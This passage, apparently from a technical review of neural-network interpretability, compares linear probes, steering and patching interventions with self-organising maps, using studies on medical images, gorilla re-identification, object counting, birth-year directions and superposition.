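In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) tried to separate these explanations for medical images by removing the directions for age and sex from the features of six models and retraining simple disease classifiers on what was left. The classifiers got worse in all 12 combinations of model and disease data. In one collection of eye photographs, where the healthy people were younger than the glaucoma patients, AUC fell by 0.03 to 0.09. When Sharma paired 79 diseased eyes with healthy eyes from people of similar age, the drop disappeared. The original classifiers had therefore probably used age as a substitute for signs of disease, because the drop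 should have remained if age and glaucoma had shared a direction in the features.

### The sex of gorillas: readable and used

In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a vision transformer that recognises individual gorillas in photographs. Its training for this task used the gorillas' identities but not their sex or age. Linear probes predicted sex with an AUC of 0.91 and age with an AUC of 0.89 for gorillas that were absent from the training data of both the transformer and the probes.

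To find out whether the transformer used a gorilla's sex, researchers steered each photograph's activations towards the opposite sex in a middle layer, then looked up the five most similar photographs of other gorillas. Steering switched 24% of the photographs from a match of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, while steering in random directions switched less than 4%. Fewer than 1% of the steered embeddings were unusually far from all the normal ones.

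Age could be read from the embeddings almost as well as sex, but steering along the age direction had a substantial effect only once many embeddings had left the normal range. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the transformer uses sex, but not that it uses age.

### Counting objects: readable but not used

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black squares and rectangles. The transformer divides an image into patches, represents each patch with a vector in every layer, and takes its answer from an additional vector, the CLS token. In the final layers, a probe could predict the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the vector of a single object's patch.

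Huang and Chang ran the transformer on an image with two objects and on a copy with one of them removed. They then copied the remaining object's vector from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Copying it in the final layers left the answer unchanged. Copying it in the middle layers switched the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, although the count was hard to read there. They found the same pattern in 20 pairs of images.

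At the output of the last layer, the result is inevitable because no later step passes information from the patches to the CLS token, which is a good reason to be careful with maps of late layers. If a researcher averages the vectors of all patches before fitting a SOM, the map could show neat groups for each count that come mostly from vectors the network no longer uses. d'Aquin suggests that the closer to the output a network represents an irrelevant concept, such as gender in some tasks, the more biased the network may be. The counting experiment shows that a concept's closeness to the output isn't enough to establish that the network uses it.

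Even when a property affects the network's output, much of the activity a probe uses to detect it may not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activity into features. Removing features that strongly affected both a truth probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

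### Why a map can miss what a probe finds

Suppose a layer has three neurons. One responds to a photograph's brightness and another to the angle of the head, and the activations of both are spread evenly between −12 and 12. The third has an activation of 1 for women and −1 for men, who are equally common at every brightness and angle. The three variances are 48, 48 and 1, so gender accounts for about 1% of the total variance.

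A SOM of 10 by 10 units would spread out over brightness and angle, with neighbouring units about 2.4 apart. Women and men differ by only 2 on the third neuron, so as long as the neighbourhood radius stays above about half a grid step, the sheet of codebook vectors stays flat, halfway between them. Apart from chance variation, each unit is then the BMU for as many women as men, so their hit maps look alike. The third neuron's component plane is near zero everywhere. But a linear probe that uses only the third neuron classifies everyone's gender correctly.

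In this example the women lie together in the layer, but the map doesn't show it. If the rest of the variance came from 99 neurons instead of two, each following a bell curve with a variance of 1, a random woman would be closer to another random woman than to a random man only about 55% of the time. The women would then hardly lie together even in the layer, yet the probe would still make no mistakes.

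Standardising the neurons would fix the map of three neurons, because gender would then account for a third of the variance. It doesn't help when gender is spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is s + 1 for women and s − 1 for men, and a second neuron's is s − 1 for women and s + 1 for men, where s is the photograph's brightness and has a variance of 99. The first neuron minus the second is always 2 for women and −2 for men, but this difference accounts for only 1% of the neurons' total variance. Standardising them leaves that share unchanged, because their variances are already equal.

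Real directions can be far smaller than this. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, looked for people's birth years in layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, an older language model. They gave the model 8,000 prompts that each named a person and ended in "was born in 19", so the next digit it predicted was the decade. To test a direction, they replaced one person's position along it with another's and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the other person's.

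| Direction | Mean squared error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 13.7, the same as without a swap |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 7.1 |
| Direction trained to make such swaps work | 6.4 |

The penalised probe's direction had a variance of 3.83, compared with 25,570 for the largest principal component. The direction therefore accounts for at most 0.015% of the layer's variance, so birth year along it would have almost no influence on a Euclidean SOM, even though changing it clearly affects the model's answers.

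The ordinary probe's direction had an even smaller variance, 0.02, and was useless for changing the decade. The probe fitted the birth years of the 8,000 people best, but in a separate test it predicted new people's birth years worse than the penalised probe. But testing on new data won't always identify such a direction. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the ordinary probe still read the hidden state better on new data, but steering along its directions did almost nothing. You therefore can't tell from a direction's variance whether the network uses it.

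### More features than neurons

Small directions may be common because networks can store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains that each feature is then a combination of many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features.

Two neurons can store three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only one feature is active, the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction is 1, and with each of the other two it is −0.5, so a probe can detect any of the three features. When all three are equally active, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same as when none is active. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

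A SOM compares whole activation vectors, so all the active features contribute to the distance. If 100 unrelated features vary equally, each accounts for 1% of the variance, and a two-dimensional grid can represent only a few of them well.

Superposition complicates interventions too. Removing the direction (1, 0) from an input where only the feature (−0.5, 0.87) is active leaves (0, 0.87), which weakens a feature that the intervention was not meant to change. *MANCE* (2026) warns that superposition and correlations in the data can both cause this kind of damage.

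### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Probes and concept activation vectors also have a weakness, because someone has to choose the property in advance. Feldhus and Kopf note that a fixed list of concepts can miss what a model has actually learned. A SOM doesn't need such a list. If a patch on the map of an age network contained mostly people with glasses, a researcher could discover that glasses matter in the layer without having thought to look for them.

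The researcher would then label new photographs for glasses, check that a probe can detect glasses among people of the same age, and steer along the probe's direction to see whether the age estimates change. The difference between the codebook vectors of two regions also gives a direction to try straight away, though perhaps not a very good one. In the gorilla network, the difference between the average male and average female vectors reached an AUC of only 0.77 for sex, compared with 0.91 for a trained probe.

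No study of concepts, classes or biases seems to have found a pattern on a SOM and then confirmed it with an intervention. Nordfors combines a picture of neurons with silencing tests, but had already proposed in an earlier paper that models keep archetypes separate from topics, so the idea didn't come from the picture.

The closest case uses a graph instead of a SOM. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the activations of each pair of neurons in a layer rise and fall together as a model reads a text. Some neurons were hubs with strong links to many others. The researchers then intervened on the top 1% of neurons in five Qwen2.5 models, measured the models' accuracy on exam questions, and concluded that the models use this structure. They did find a pattern in the activity before running the causal test, but they identified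 hubs by their links and not by what the neurons respond to. The result therefore concerns general performance and doesn't show that the models use any particular concept.
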